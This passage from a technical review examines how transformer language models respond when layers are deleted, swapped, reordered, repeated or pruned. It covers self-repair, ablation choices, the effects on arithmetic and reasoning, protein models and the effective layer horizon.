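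Some training methods could produce this robustness. Stochastic depth skips random layers during training, so a model trained with it would learn to cope with a missing layer, but Veit's team did not use it. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training. Lad and colleagues suggest that dropout may be one reason why GPT-2 shows smoother trends across layers than Pythia, but the middle layers of both families are robust.

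### Why a swap can cost less than a deletion

A little algebra shows why order may hardly matter. Write $f$ and $g$ for the updates of two neighbouring layers and $h$ for the state that enters the first. In the normal order, the result is $h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))$. If $f(h)$ is small, then $g(h+f(h)) \approx g(h) + Dg\,f(h)$, where $Dg$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $h$. Treating the swapped order in the same way gives

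$$\text{normal} \approx h + f + g + Dg\,f, \qquad \text{swapped} \approx h + f + g + Df\,g.$$

The sum $f + g$ appears in both, so the two results differ by only

$$Dg\,f - Df\,g.$$

Each term is an update multiplied by a derivative. If both are small, their product is much smaller than either. Deleting the first layer, by contrast, removes $f$. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) states the general result that reversing the order of residual updates scaled by a step size $\tau$ changes the result by an amount proportional to $\tau^2$, while each update is proportional to $\tau$.

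For a case we can compute exactly, let the state have two numbers and let each layer multiply it by a matrix:

$$f(h) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} h, \qquad g(h) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} h.$$

The first layer adds a tenth of the second number to the first, and the second layer adds a tenth of the first number to the second. Starting from (1, 1), the results are as follows.

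| Layers run | Result | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---:|
| $f$, then $g$ (normal) | (1.10, 1.11) | 0 |
| $g$ only ($f$ deleted) | (1.00, 1.10) | 0.10 |
| $f$ only ($g$ deleted) | (1.10, 1.00) | 0.11 |
| $g$, then $f$ (swapped) | (1.11, 1.10) | 0.014 |
| $f$ twice ($g$ replaced by a copy of $f$) | (1.20, 1.00) | 0.15 |

Deleting a layer changes the output by about 0.1, and swapping the two layers changes each number by 0.01. Yet the layers do different things. Their updates are perpendicular, and replacing one with the other does more harm than deleting it. So when swapping two layers barely changes a model's output, their updates nearly commute, usually because they are small, but the layers may still do different jobs.

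The advantage of swapping over deleting disappears when updates are large. If we change both entries from 0.1 to 1, the swap moves the result by 1.41, exactly as far as deleting $f$ does. This helps explain why the first layer is so sensitive, since it turns the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees in the Pythia models. In the middle layers of real models, updates are often about 0.3 times as long as the stream. If the derivatives were about that size too, each term in the swap error would be about 0.09, which is smaller than 0.3 but not ten times smaller.

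Derivatives can be large even when updates are small. Suppose $f$ writes "Mars" into the stream, and $g$ adds "red" only if "Mars" is already there. In the swapped order, $g$ runs before "Mars" is written and adds nothing, so the swap has the same effect as deleting $g$. Harmless swaps in the middle of a model suggest that a layer rarely depends this strongly on the one directly below it, at least on ordinary text. They provide little evidence about longer chains of computation, because swapping neighbours leaves every other pair of layers in its original order.

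Measuring the effect by KL divergence rather than by the change in the hidden state can also make swaps look much safer relative to deletions. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the scores, so a tenfold difference in the hidden state becomes about a hundredfold difference in KL.

### Whether swappable layers are interchangeable

Researchers have also run the test in the last row of the table on real models. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes replacement, which overwrites one layer with a copy of another, from interchange, which swaps the two. In every pair tested, interchange changed the output no more than replacement did.

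How well a layer can replace its neighbour depends on the model. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, replacing a layer with its neighbour gave a KL divergence below 0.10 nats for 22 of the 23 adjacent pairs, and 2.60 nats for the first two layers. In Qwen3-8B, the average over neighbouring pairs was 1.13 nats. These figures use the worse of the two possible replacements in each pair, but Qwen3-8B still averaged 0.37 nats with the better one. Neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B are therefore much poorer copies of each other than those in GPT-2 Medium. The low values in GPT-2 Medium don't prove that its layers are similar, since replacing one very small update with another does little harm whatever they contain.

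The test also showed that similarity between hidden states is a poor guide to which layer to delete. When Garcia deleted one layer of Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 9.6 percent if the layer was chosen by CKA, the similarity measure that ignores rotation, and by 2.5 percent if it was chosen by interchange. The gap between replacement and interchange also grew during the training of two Pythia models, so it is at least partly learned.

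Lad and colleagues examined swapped layers more directly by comparing the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP before and after a swap in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Most components wrote in much the same direction after moving to their new position. In the second half of both models, the MLPs' outputs were also nearly perpendicular to those of their neighbours. This resembles the toy example, where two layers with unrelated outputs commute almost perfectly.

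The MLPs in the earlier middle layers behaved differently. When the team moved one of them a place forward, its output was more like that of the layer it had replaced than like its own usual output. The team sees this as evidence of iterative inference, with neighbouring layers able to perform each other's functions. This is better evidence that their functions overlap than the harmlessness of the swap alone, but it comes from two models and applies to only part of the stack.

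### Compensation by later layers

Deletion measures how the model performs without a layer, which may differ from what the layer normally contributes. In a hypothetical network of ten layers, each layer closes 20 percent of the remaining gap between the current prediction and the final one. The intact network leaves $0.8^{10}$ of the original gap, or 0.107, and with any one layer missing it leaves $0.8^9$, or 0.134. The first layer normally closes 0.2 of the gap, but deleting it increases the gap left at the end by only 0.027, because the layers after it have more left to correct and so correct more.

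In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer compensated for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. This happened even in models trained without dropout. The team also found that late MLPs normally lower the score of the most likely token, and that most interventions on one layer affected only a few later layers.

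Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, ignoring anything later layers do with that output. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the final score by only 0.2, later components made up the other 0.3.

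"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair for many late-layer attention heads across several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Self-repair is therefore far less regular than the correction in the ten-layer example, where each layer always removes the same share of the remaining error.

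Some of the repair doesn't involve any layer correcting anything. A head that supports the right answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which raises all the remaining scores. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

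where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a score of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 that falls to zero, and a divisor ratio of 1.02. The score then drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no later layer has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. With the earlier output gone, there is less to cancel, and the result looks like compensation.

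Self-repair complicates the use of deletion to rank layers by importance, but gradual refinement also predicts it. Rushing and Nanda present their evidence for this connection as preliminary. Results from Tao and colleagues weaken the assumption that later layers specifically repair the damage. In six training runs of Pythia 160M, they compared an early checkpoint with the final model. The average update grew from 0.39 to 0.59 times the length of the hidden state, so deletion removed more. When the team rescaled the missing updates to matching relative sizes, the effect on the output was about 9 percent smaller in the final model. The upper layers had become slightly less sensitive to a disturbance of a given size, but this result depended on the disturbance's size and direction. The team found no sign that the upper layers compensated specifically for the missing layer.

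### What stands in for the missing update

Deleting a layer is the same as setting its update to zero, which researchers call zero ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares it with other options. Mean ablation replaces the update with its average over many texts, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathbb{E}[F_l]$, and resample ablation uses the update from a different text. Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss.

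The difference matters because zero may be an unusual output for a layer. Suppose a layer adds (5, 0) to the stream for every text, plus either (0, 0.1) or (0, −0.1) depending on what the text says. Deleting the layer removes a vector of length 5, and later layers may fail only because they have always received it. Mean ablation removes only the part of length 0.1, which is all the information the layer supplied. Belrose and colleagues used mean ablation in their tests of the tuned lens for this reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero an arbitrary value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model had to keep more of its components to perform well when the others were set to zero than when they were set to their averages.

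If zero ablation is usually the harsher test, the robustness of middle layers is probably not an artefact of it. It isn't always harsher, though. Rushing and Nanda found a head whose zero ablation could raise the correct token's score even where the head had supported that token, purely through the normalisation step.

Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation so that their deletions would match their swaps, but this makes two of their findings harder to interpret. The collapse after deleting the first layer could come partly from losing that layer's average output. A swap keeps the average output of both layers in the residual stream, while a deletion removes one of them, which could explain part of the advantage of swapping. Repeating the comparison with mean ablation would show how much of that advantage comes from the missing average.

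### Four proposed stages

Because sensitivity varies so much with depth, Lad and colleagues propose that a model's layers fall into four stages.

The first is detokenization, in which early layers assemble pieces of words into whole words and names. The team found that attention concentrates on the last few tokens in these layers and spreads out in later ones. They also found heads that join word pieces. In one such head in Pythia 2.8B, the last piece of a long word such as "refurbishments" attends most strongly to the first piece, which doesn't happen in a control set of unrelated tokens. As further evidence, they cite the damage from removing the first layer, which they describe as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. But first-layer attention can already use earlier tokens, so that description strictly fits only the first MLP in models like Pythia, where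 attention and MLP run in parallel.

In the second stage, feature engineering, the model works out properties of the text without yet turning them into a prediction. To test this, the team trained linear classifiers on hidden states to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the lower layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. But the effect is small, since the plotted accuracies for five models lie roughly between 52 and 63 percent and guessing would give 50. The logit lens gave high-entropy predictions in this stage, which the team takes to mean that the model has found the features but not yet used them to choose a word.

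From about the middle of the stack, the entropy of the lens's prediction and its KL divergence from the final output fall steadily. The team calls this stage prediction ensembling and links it to prediction neurons, which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and have little effect on the rest. In all 16 models, these neurons start to appear around the midpoint and become more common in later layers. Many of them would support the same prediction, so deleting one layer would remove only part of that support.

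In the last few layers, suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs' outputs reach their largest norm. The team named this stage residual sharpening because it seems to remove leftover features and make the prediction more definite. When the team ran blocks of layers from the second half twice, the output's entropy fell, which fits this description. The NeurIPS version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the stage residual calibration and calls the whole scheme a hypothesis, where the earlier version called it a framework.

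The team warns that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that a layer may belong to more than one. The stages describe average behaviour, and individual tokens may be processed differently. The team did not establish why models differ, for example in how much the last layer matters.

The stages conflict with the strictest form of gradual refinement, in which every layer improves a prediction that is already present. The first stage builds the representation that the later stages depend on, and the second makes little progress towards the next token. The stages conflict less with the original version of the idea, for image networks, in which successive blocks refine one set of features before the network moves on to the next. The second stage could be refining features and the third refining the prediction.

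The evidence that the second stage makes little progress is also weak, because it comes from the plain logit lens, which is unreliable in lower layers. In the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B, every layer's update had a small component that lowered the loss, so an update can consist mostly of features for later use and still improve the prediction a little.

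## Removing, reordering and repeating blocks of middle layers

Changing a whole block of middle layers is a harder test than deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours, because those smaller changes leave almost all the other layers running in their usual order. The experiments suggest that middle layers can largely use one another's output but do different jobs. The order in which they run also matters much more for arithmetic than for ordinary text.

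### Six ways to run the middle of a network

Sun and colleagues ran the most varied set of tests. They used the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They left the first and last layers alone and changed a block of middle layers, widening the block step by step. They kept Llama's weights frozen. The standard tests for BERT include further training, which gave the rearranged model a chance to adapt, so they also ran a version that trained only a new output layer.

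The table shows what each variant would run in place of layers 14 to 18 of Llama, from the most harmful to the least.

| Variant | What runs instead of 14-15-16-17-18 |
|---|---|
| Copies of the centre layer | 16-16-16-16-16 |
| Skipping | nothing |
| Parallel | all five layers on the same input, with their outputs averaged |
| Reversed | 18-17-16-15-14 |
| Random order | for example 15-18-14-17-16 (average of ten random orders) |
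| Looped parallel | the parallel step three times in a row |

For Llama, the team took the median score on five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is the intact model. Replacing the block with copies of the centre layer quickly brought the score down to random guessing. The score declined gradually with the other variants as the block widened. Skipping the same fraction of layers had a similar effect in the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Mistral 7B, which has a similar design, behaved much like Llama, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering.

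Running the block of middle layers in reverse worked better than skipping it, which is good evidence that these layers share a format. If a layer couldn't use the output of layers that normally come after it, the reversed block would mostly add noise, and skipping it would work better. This result is stronger evidence than the high cosine similarity of the layers' hidden states, because it depends on what the layers do with those states.

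Running the layers in random order probably does better than reversing them because a random order keeps half the pairs of layers in their original order on average, while reversal keeps none.

It is less obvious why running the layers in parallel does worse than running them backwards. Part of the reason may be the averaging. If $M$ layers all receive the state $h$, and each one's output includes the residual stream, the average is

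$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \big(h + F_j(h)\big) = h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j F_j(h).$$

The stream therefore receives only $1/M$ of the layers' combined update. With five layers, one parallel step adds a fifth of the total and three steps add about three fifths. This would explain why looping helps, and why the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block.

Sun's team tried loops for a different reason. Some layers may contribute only after another layer has written output they depend on, and a second pass makes that output available to them. Under either explanation, wider blocks should need more loops. Summing the parallel updates instead of averaging them would help distinguish the two, because it restores the full size of the update without giving any layer a second pass.

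### Why copies of one layer do worst

Replacing layers 14 to 18 with five copies of layer 16 makes the model perform far worse, so the middle layers have different functions even though they share a format. The high similarity of their hidden states therefore doesn't show that they do the same thing.

Copies do even worse than skipping, although both variants lose the functions of the other four layers, probably because the copies push the stream too far in one direction. Suppose the stream has length 1 and each update has length 0.3 and is perpendicular to the stream. Five updates that are also perpendicular to each other add up to a length of 0.67 and turn the stream by 34 degrees. Five identical updates add up to 1.5 and turn it by 56 degrees. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they compared hidden states. After skipping, the remaining layers had much the same pattern of similarities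 as in the intact model, but with copies the states drifted apart from one copy to the next.

Repeating a layer only once does much less damage. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia replaced layer 5 with a second copy of layer 4, and perplexity rose by 6.6 percent. Running layer 5 twice instead raised it by 5.5 percent, and skipping layer 5 raised it by 5.1 percent. Both repetitions were therefore slightly worse than skipping layer 5, even though layers 4 and 5 were the most interchangeable of the model's 276 pairs.

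Garcia also replaced both layers with a single layer that used the average of their weights, and perplexity rose by 677 percent. The two layers have similar effects on the output, but their weights are not similar enough to average.

### Arithmetic and the order of steps

In Sun's experiments, performance fell fastest on GSM8K (school math word problems) and ARC (science exam questions). It fell more slowly on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. GSM8K was also the only benchmark where the parallel variant's performance didn't decline gradually.

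One of the answers suggests that the difficulty lies in the arithmetic. The problem was to find the total cost of three sets of clothes. With a few of its central layers running in parallel, Llama set up the right calculation but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50, and 42 × 3 as 142 instead of 126. Multiplication involves steps that depend on each other, such as carrying a digit, and layers running in parallel can't use each other's results. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematics and reasoning depend more on layer order than common-sense tasks do. They consider this consistent with the hypothesis that some order-dependent reasoning happens within a single pass through the model.

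However, a steep fall in GSM8K scores doesn't by itself show that layer order matters within a pass. A written solution takes many tokens, and one mistake can spoil it. If a change to the layers lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9 to 99 percent, the chance of getting 100 steps right falls from 90 to 37 percent. The score on a multiple-choice test that needs only one step would barely change. We need an arithmetic test with one-token answers to separate this buildup of errors from any effect of order within a pass.

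Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, ran such a test, giving models 200 problems like (7 + 5) − 6, each with a single-digit answer, and checking whether the correct digit was the model's top prediction. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting just one layer near the middle of the stack substantially lowered accuracy, and the layers with this effect were roughly those whose deletion hurt GSM8K performance. Compounding errors can't explain this result, since the model produces only one token. The result shows that particular layers matter for arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether their order matters, because the team only deleted layers and didn't rearrange them.

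The same study found that deleting a single layer could make a model much worse at writing code, and that the depths at which this happened differed between models. Without layer 23, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B often failed to match brackets. Single deletions mostly did not affect summaries of news articles. The robustness of middle layers on ordinary text is therefore an average over tasks, some of which rely heavily on one or two layers.

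### Pruning whole blocks

Engineers had a practical reason to remove blocks of layers, since a shorter network takes less compute to run. Two studies from March 2024 popularized the idea, and both used similarity between hidden states to decide which layers to remove.

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* looked for a run of $n$ consecutive layers that together change the hidden state as little as possible. Its criterion is the angle between the state that enters the run and the state that leaves it, measured at the last token and scaled so that opposite directions have a distance of 1:

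$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}.$$

The researchers removed the run of layers with the smallest distance and then repaired the model with a little further training. They tested models with 32 to 80 layers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat up to a threshold and then dropped to the level of random guessing. The threshold was about 45 to 55 percent of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the first Qwen models.

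After repair, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump where MMLU collapsed. Performance on GSM8K got worse with any amount of pruning. With repair, removing the deepest layers except the last worked nearly as well as choosing a block by its angle. That rule needs no similarity measurements, so the success of pruning is weak evidence that the angle identifies unneeded layers.

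In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored each layer separately by its Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output. They then removed the lowest-scoring layers without further training. Removing 27 percent of Llama 2 7B's parameters this way lowered its MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, a test of writing one-sentence summaries, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The model could no longer summarise, yet its average over all 13 benchmarks was still 86 percent of the original.

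The larger Llama 2 13B kept most of its summarising ability after losing ten of its 40 layers, scoring 17.6 compared with 23.5 before. Removing many layers can therefore make summarising collapse in one model but not in another, whereas both models tend to remain able to choose among given answers.

Low Block Influence is also an unreliable guide to which layers are safe to remove. Garcia used it to choose three layers to remove from Llama 3.1 8B. Removing those layers (2, 3 and 5) raised perplexity by 490 percent, while removing three layers chosen at random raised it by 40 percent. The early layers have low Block Influence because they change the direction of the residual stream only slightly, but later layers depend on what they add.

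Removing several layers together also harms the model more than their individual effects combined. In GPT-2 Medium, removing layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised perplexity by 5 to 6.5 percent, but removing all three raised it by 22 percent. If the separate effects had simply compounded, the increase would have been about 18 percent. We would expect this if the remaining layers partly compensate for a missing one.

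### Long answers and reasoning models

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy declined gradually on MMLU, but on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, it collapsed after they removed a single layer and was near zero once they had removed a tenth of the layers.

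In a second comparison, Qwen3-8B had fixed limits of 512 to 8,192 tokens for its reasoning. With one layer removed, the model remained fairly accurate and still benefited from longer reasoning. With two or three removed, its accuracy dropped sharply and extra tokens hardly helped. Removing just one layer badly affected the smaller model. It often found a correct intermediate result and then repeated itself, in one case writing over and over that 17 divides the same number.

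Such loops are a failure of long generation and don't necessarily mean that the model has lost a computation. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Shrestha's team found that in Llama and Qwen, text quality remained largely intact near the layers whose deletion hurt mathematics and code most. In Mistral 7B, however, removing layer 24 made the model ramble after its answers without making the answers worse.

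After layers are removed, further training restores performance on knowledge tests much better than on reasoning tests. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from three models, then trained all the remaining weights on solutions to GSM8K problems that the intact models had generated. This setup favoured recovery because the training problems came from the same benchmark as the test.

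| Model | Intact | Pruned | Best after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | not stated | 11.3% |

After lighter, more general training, the pruned Llama model kept about 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tasks that required it to write an answer. Wang and colleagues likewise found that training on up to 10,000 worked solutions didn't restore the benefit of longer reasoning. They leave open whether training on the scale of the original run would restore it.

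Large-scale retraining doesn't always restore what a model loses when layers are removed. To make Minitron, Nvidia removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then trained the model on about 94 billion tokens. Accuracy on the one-digit arithmetic test fell from 58 percent in the original to 13 percent after pruning, and the later training didn't restore it. Shrestha's team treats this case as only suggestive, because Minitron's developers reported better results after further stages of training that the public version didn't go through.

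These findings fit with *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), which found that early layers matter most for predicting text and retrieving facts, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generation. They also show why perplexity is a poor test of gradual refinement. In one of Shrestha's examples, removing a few deep layers made the model answer 364 for 32 × 6. If deep layers only sharpened an existing prediction, removing a few should have made the answer less certain rather than wrong.

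### Protein models as a check outside text

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, written with about 20 symbols. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 of these models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, as GPT-2 predicts the next token. Others fill in masked positions or build up a sequence over several passes.

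The team adapted a method from Csordás and colleagues, skipping one layer at some positions in the sequence and measuring how much the later layers changed at other positions. In most models, skipping an early layer had large effects, while skipping a late one had small effects. This contrast generally grew with model size. In the ESM2 family, it was faint at 35 million parameters, clear at 150 million and strongest at 15 billion.

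Predictions of how mutations affect a protein showed a similar pattern. The team read a prediction from every layer and compared it with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments. In ESM2 models with at least 650 million parameters, the predictions were already good by the middle layers and improved little near the end. They also improved little over the first half of the stack, so most of the gain came from a limited range of layers.

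ESM3 and ProGen3 were exceptions. ESM3 was trained on protein structure as well as sequence, and its earliest layers were the weakest. Its predictions of mutation effects hardly improved over the first 60 percent of the layers. In those layers, its representations of a protein's sequence and structure were very similar, so the team suggests that the early layers mainly bring the two into a common form. In ProGen3, which uses only part of its weights for each token, the contrast between early and late layers didn't grow with model size.

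The study makes it unlikely that weak late layers are specific to language or next-token prediction, though ESM3 shows that the weak layers need not be the late ones. The study's main measurement covers only a layer's effects on other positions, so a late layer that does important work at its own position would look weak. The team also skipped layers one at a time and never reordered them, so the results don't show whether order matters in protein models.

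### Testing layer separation directly

None of these experiments isolates the effect of layer separation. When Sun's team reversed a wider block, they moved more layers and moved them further on average. The average layer moves 2.4 places in a reversed block of five layers and 7.5 places in a block of 15. The extra damage could come from the number of layers disturbed, the distance they move, or both.

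A graded test would take a single layer $l$ and move it $k$ places up the stack, so that the layers run in the order $l+1, \dots, l+k, l$. If updates are small, the resulting change in the hidden state is approximately

$$\sum_{m=l+1}^{l+k}\big(DF_l\,F_m - DF_m\,F_l\big),$$

where $DF_l$ is the matrix of derivatives of layer $l$'s update. Each term is the error from reversing one pair of layers, as in a swap of two neighbours. Moving the layer one place further adds one more pair, and the two layers in that pair are $k$ apart in the original stack. The extra damage at each step would therefore show how much the order of two layers matters at that separation. If layers depend mainly on their near neighbours, damage should level off as $k$ grows. If distant layers depend on each other just as much, it should keep rising.

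The test also needs to control for the amount of disturbance. Moving one layer four places reverses the order of four pairs of layers, and so does swapping four separate pairs of neighbours. In both cases, the layers' movements add up to eight places. The two changes differ only in how far apart the reversed layers are, so a difference in damage would suggest that separation matters, provided the experimenters average over many starting layers. Deleting the same layer gives a second comparison, because once moving a layer does as much harm as deleting it, the layer is no longer useful in its new position.

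No published study of a language model appears to have run this test. Garcia came closest by swapping pairs of layers up to three places apart in Qwen3-8B and measuring the KL divergence from the intact model's output. The divergence stayed below 0.10 nats for 18 of the 35 neighbouring pairs, but for none of the 67 pairs two or three places apart. Damage therefore seems to increase with the distance between the swapped layers. But a swap also changes the order of both layers relative to every layer between them. Swapping neighbours reverses the order of one pair of layers, while swapping layers two or three places apart reverses three or five pairs, respectively. This difference alone could explain the increase in damage.

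Most of Garcia's results on the distance between layers compare swapping two layers with copying one over the other. In Qwen3-8B, swapping adjacent layers did on average 0.37 times as much damage as copying. The ratio was 0.79 for layers two apart and 0.96 for layers three apart. In small models that Garcia trained from scratch, swapping was typically more harmful than copying for layers three or four apart. These comparisons suggest that keeping both layers helps mainly when they are close together, but they don't show how quickly the damage itself grows with distance.

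When one layer was copied over another in GPT-2 Medium, however, the distance between them hardly mattered within that group of layers. The divergence was 0.036 nats for layers 4 and 5 and 0.043 nats for layers 4 and 7. It exceeded 2 nats for every pair that included the first or last layer. Copying tests whether one layer can replace another, so these results don't show what happens when a layer moves.

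*Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) studies SegFormer, a transformer that labels the parts of an image. It reports that moving a function to another depth has a meaningfully different effect from deleting it, but doesn't claim that this holds for transformers in general.

The full test would take little compute. Moving each of 24 middle layers by up to eight places in either direction would require at most 384 altered models, with no training. Garcia's measurements on 102 pairs of layers in Qwen3-8B took about seven minutes on a single chip.

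## How far a layer's output reaches

Swapping two layers shows whether their order matters, but not how much one layer depends on another's output. To measure this dependence, researchers keep the layers in order, remove the output of layer $l$ and measure how much the output of a later layer $m$ changes. The effect often shrinks as the separation $m - l$ grows, but it also depends heavily on where the two layers are in the stack, and some layers strongly affect others that are far away.

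### How the growing stream dilutes old outputs

A layer normalises the residual stream before reading it, so the effect of an earlier output depends on its size relative to the whole stream. In many transformers the stream's length grows roughly exponentially, by about 5 percent per layer. At that rate, a stream of length 100 reaches $100 \times 1.05^{30} \approx 432$ after 30 layers. If an MLP adds an output of length 5 when the stream's length is 100, that output shrinks from 5 percent of the stream's length to about 1.2 percent over those 30 layers, even though no layer removes any of it.

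*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) gives an exact formula for the growth at each layer. If $\alpha$ is the length of the update divided by the length of the stream, and $c$ is the cosine between the two, then

$$\frac{\|h_{l+1}\|}{\|h_l\|} = \sqrt{1 + \alpha^2 + 2\alpha c}.$$

Perpendicular updates ($c = 0$) produce 5 percent growth if they are 0.32 times as long as the stream, a ratio close to those measured in real models. The growth rate is very sensitive to the cosine. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the stream grows by 4.4 percent if $c = 0$, by 8.6 percent if $c = 0.15$, and not at all if $c = -0.15$. Since Llama 3.1 70B switches from partly erasing the stream to mostly reinforcing it, a single growth rate for the whole stack is only an average.

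Adding vectors doesn't by itself make the stream's length grow exponentially. Csordás and colleagues point out that before training, the outputs of all sublayers (the attention and MLP parts of each layer) have the same expected length, because normalisation gives them inputs of the same size. If those outputs are also perpendicular, the stream's length grows only with the square root of the number of layers. Faster growth requires later layers to write longer outputs, which *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes as a burden on training. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that growth in transformers trained with weight decay can be at most exponential, but this doesn't explain why models come near that limit. One guess is that it is easier to outweigh an old feature with slightly larger new ones than to cancel it exactly.

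How the stream grows determines whether an output's dilution depends on how many layers ago it was written. Suppose the stream starts from zero and every layer writes a perpendicular output of length 1. At layer 40 the stream has length $\sqrt{40}$, so every earlier output is 16 percent as long as the stream, whether it comes from the first layer or the one just before. If outputs instead grow in proportion to the stream, each layer shrinks the relative size of every older output by the same factor, so that size depends only on how many layers ago the output was written. Recent outputs then make up more of the stream only because later layers write longer ones.

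A layer's output can still have a large influence when its relative size is small, because each layer responds to particular directions. If only one earlier layer writes along the direction for "Mars", a later layer can offset 30 layers of dilution by weighting that direction 4.3 times as heavily. Layers in between can also amplify the feature.

### The effective layer horizon

We can test reliance on old outputs by hiding them. Suppose layer $n$ reads only what the previous $k$ layers wrote:

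$$h_n^{(k)} = \sum_{j=n-k}^{n-1} F_j(h_j).$$

The effective layer horizon is the smallest $k$ for which the model behaves almost as before. With a horizon of 1, every computation would have to pass through every layer. If the last layer needs to read the embedding directly, the horizon must be as long as the whole network. A short horizon would therefore be evidence against Veit et al.'s idea that residual networks work mainly through short paths that skip most layers.

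Joseph Miller limited how far back each sublayer could read (its horizon) in two versions of GPT-2. The 12-layer version seemed too small to have an effective horizon. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the loss fell smoothly as the horizon grew, from almost 9 at the shortest horizons towards the normal value of 3.14. It fell fastest between horizons of 10 and 25. Miller inferred from the curve that the importance of earlier layers decays roughly exponentially with distance.

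The curve only partly supports that reading. If importance decayed exponentially from the start, the steepest improvement would come at the shortest horizons, but it doesn't. This may be because a model with a very short horizon is too badly damaged for a few more layers to help. Guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so a model with a loss near 9 is close to useless. Dilution at 5 percent per layer is also slow, leaving an output with 61 percent of its original relative size after 10 layers and 30 percent after 25.

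A simpler explanation for the flattening at long horizons is that longer horizons restrict fewer layers. A horizon of $k$ changes nothing for the first $k$ layers, because every layer below them is within the horizon. In a 48-layer model, a horizon of 10 restricts about 38 layers, but a horizon of 40 restricts only about eight. Extending the horizon would therefore help less and less even if every link between two layers mattered equally. Testing horizons of up to 20 layers, and applying them only from layer 20 upward, would restrict the same layers each time, but would leave out the lower layers.

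The experiment also hides the embedding and the average outputs of distant layers, so some of the damage may come from missing constants, as it can when a whole layer is deleted. Replacing the hidden outputs with their averages would restore those constants.

Even a clean measurement of the horizon would cover only direct reading. Suppose layer 5 writes "Mars", layer 15 reads it and writes "red", and layer 25 uses "red". Layer 5 then determines what layer 25 does, even if the horizon is only 10 layers.

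### Skipping a layer and tracking the consequences

Csordás's team measured total influence, including effects that pass through the layers in between. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, once normally and once for each skipped layer $s$, and recorded how much the output of every later layer $m$ changed:

$$E(s, m) = \frac{\|F_m(\bar h_m) - F_m(h_m)\|}{\|F_m(h_m)\|},$$

where $\bar h_m$ is the hidden state that reaches layer $m$ when the model skips layer $s$. They kept the largest value over all prompts and token positions, in case a deep computation needs some layers only rarely. A low value is therefore good evidence of weak influence on these problems, whereas a high one may come from a single token.

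Layers in the first half strongly influenced later layers, but those in the second half had little influence on one another. Yet skipping a layer in the second half changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier one. The second-half layers therefore seem to make useful corrections to the prediction without relying much on one another's corrections. This fits refinement by many nearly independent contributions better than a chain of steps that each need the previous result.

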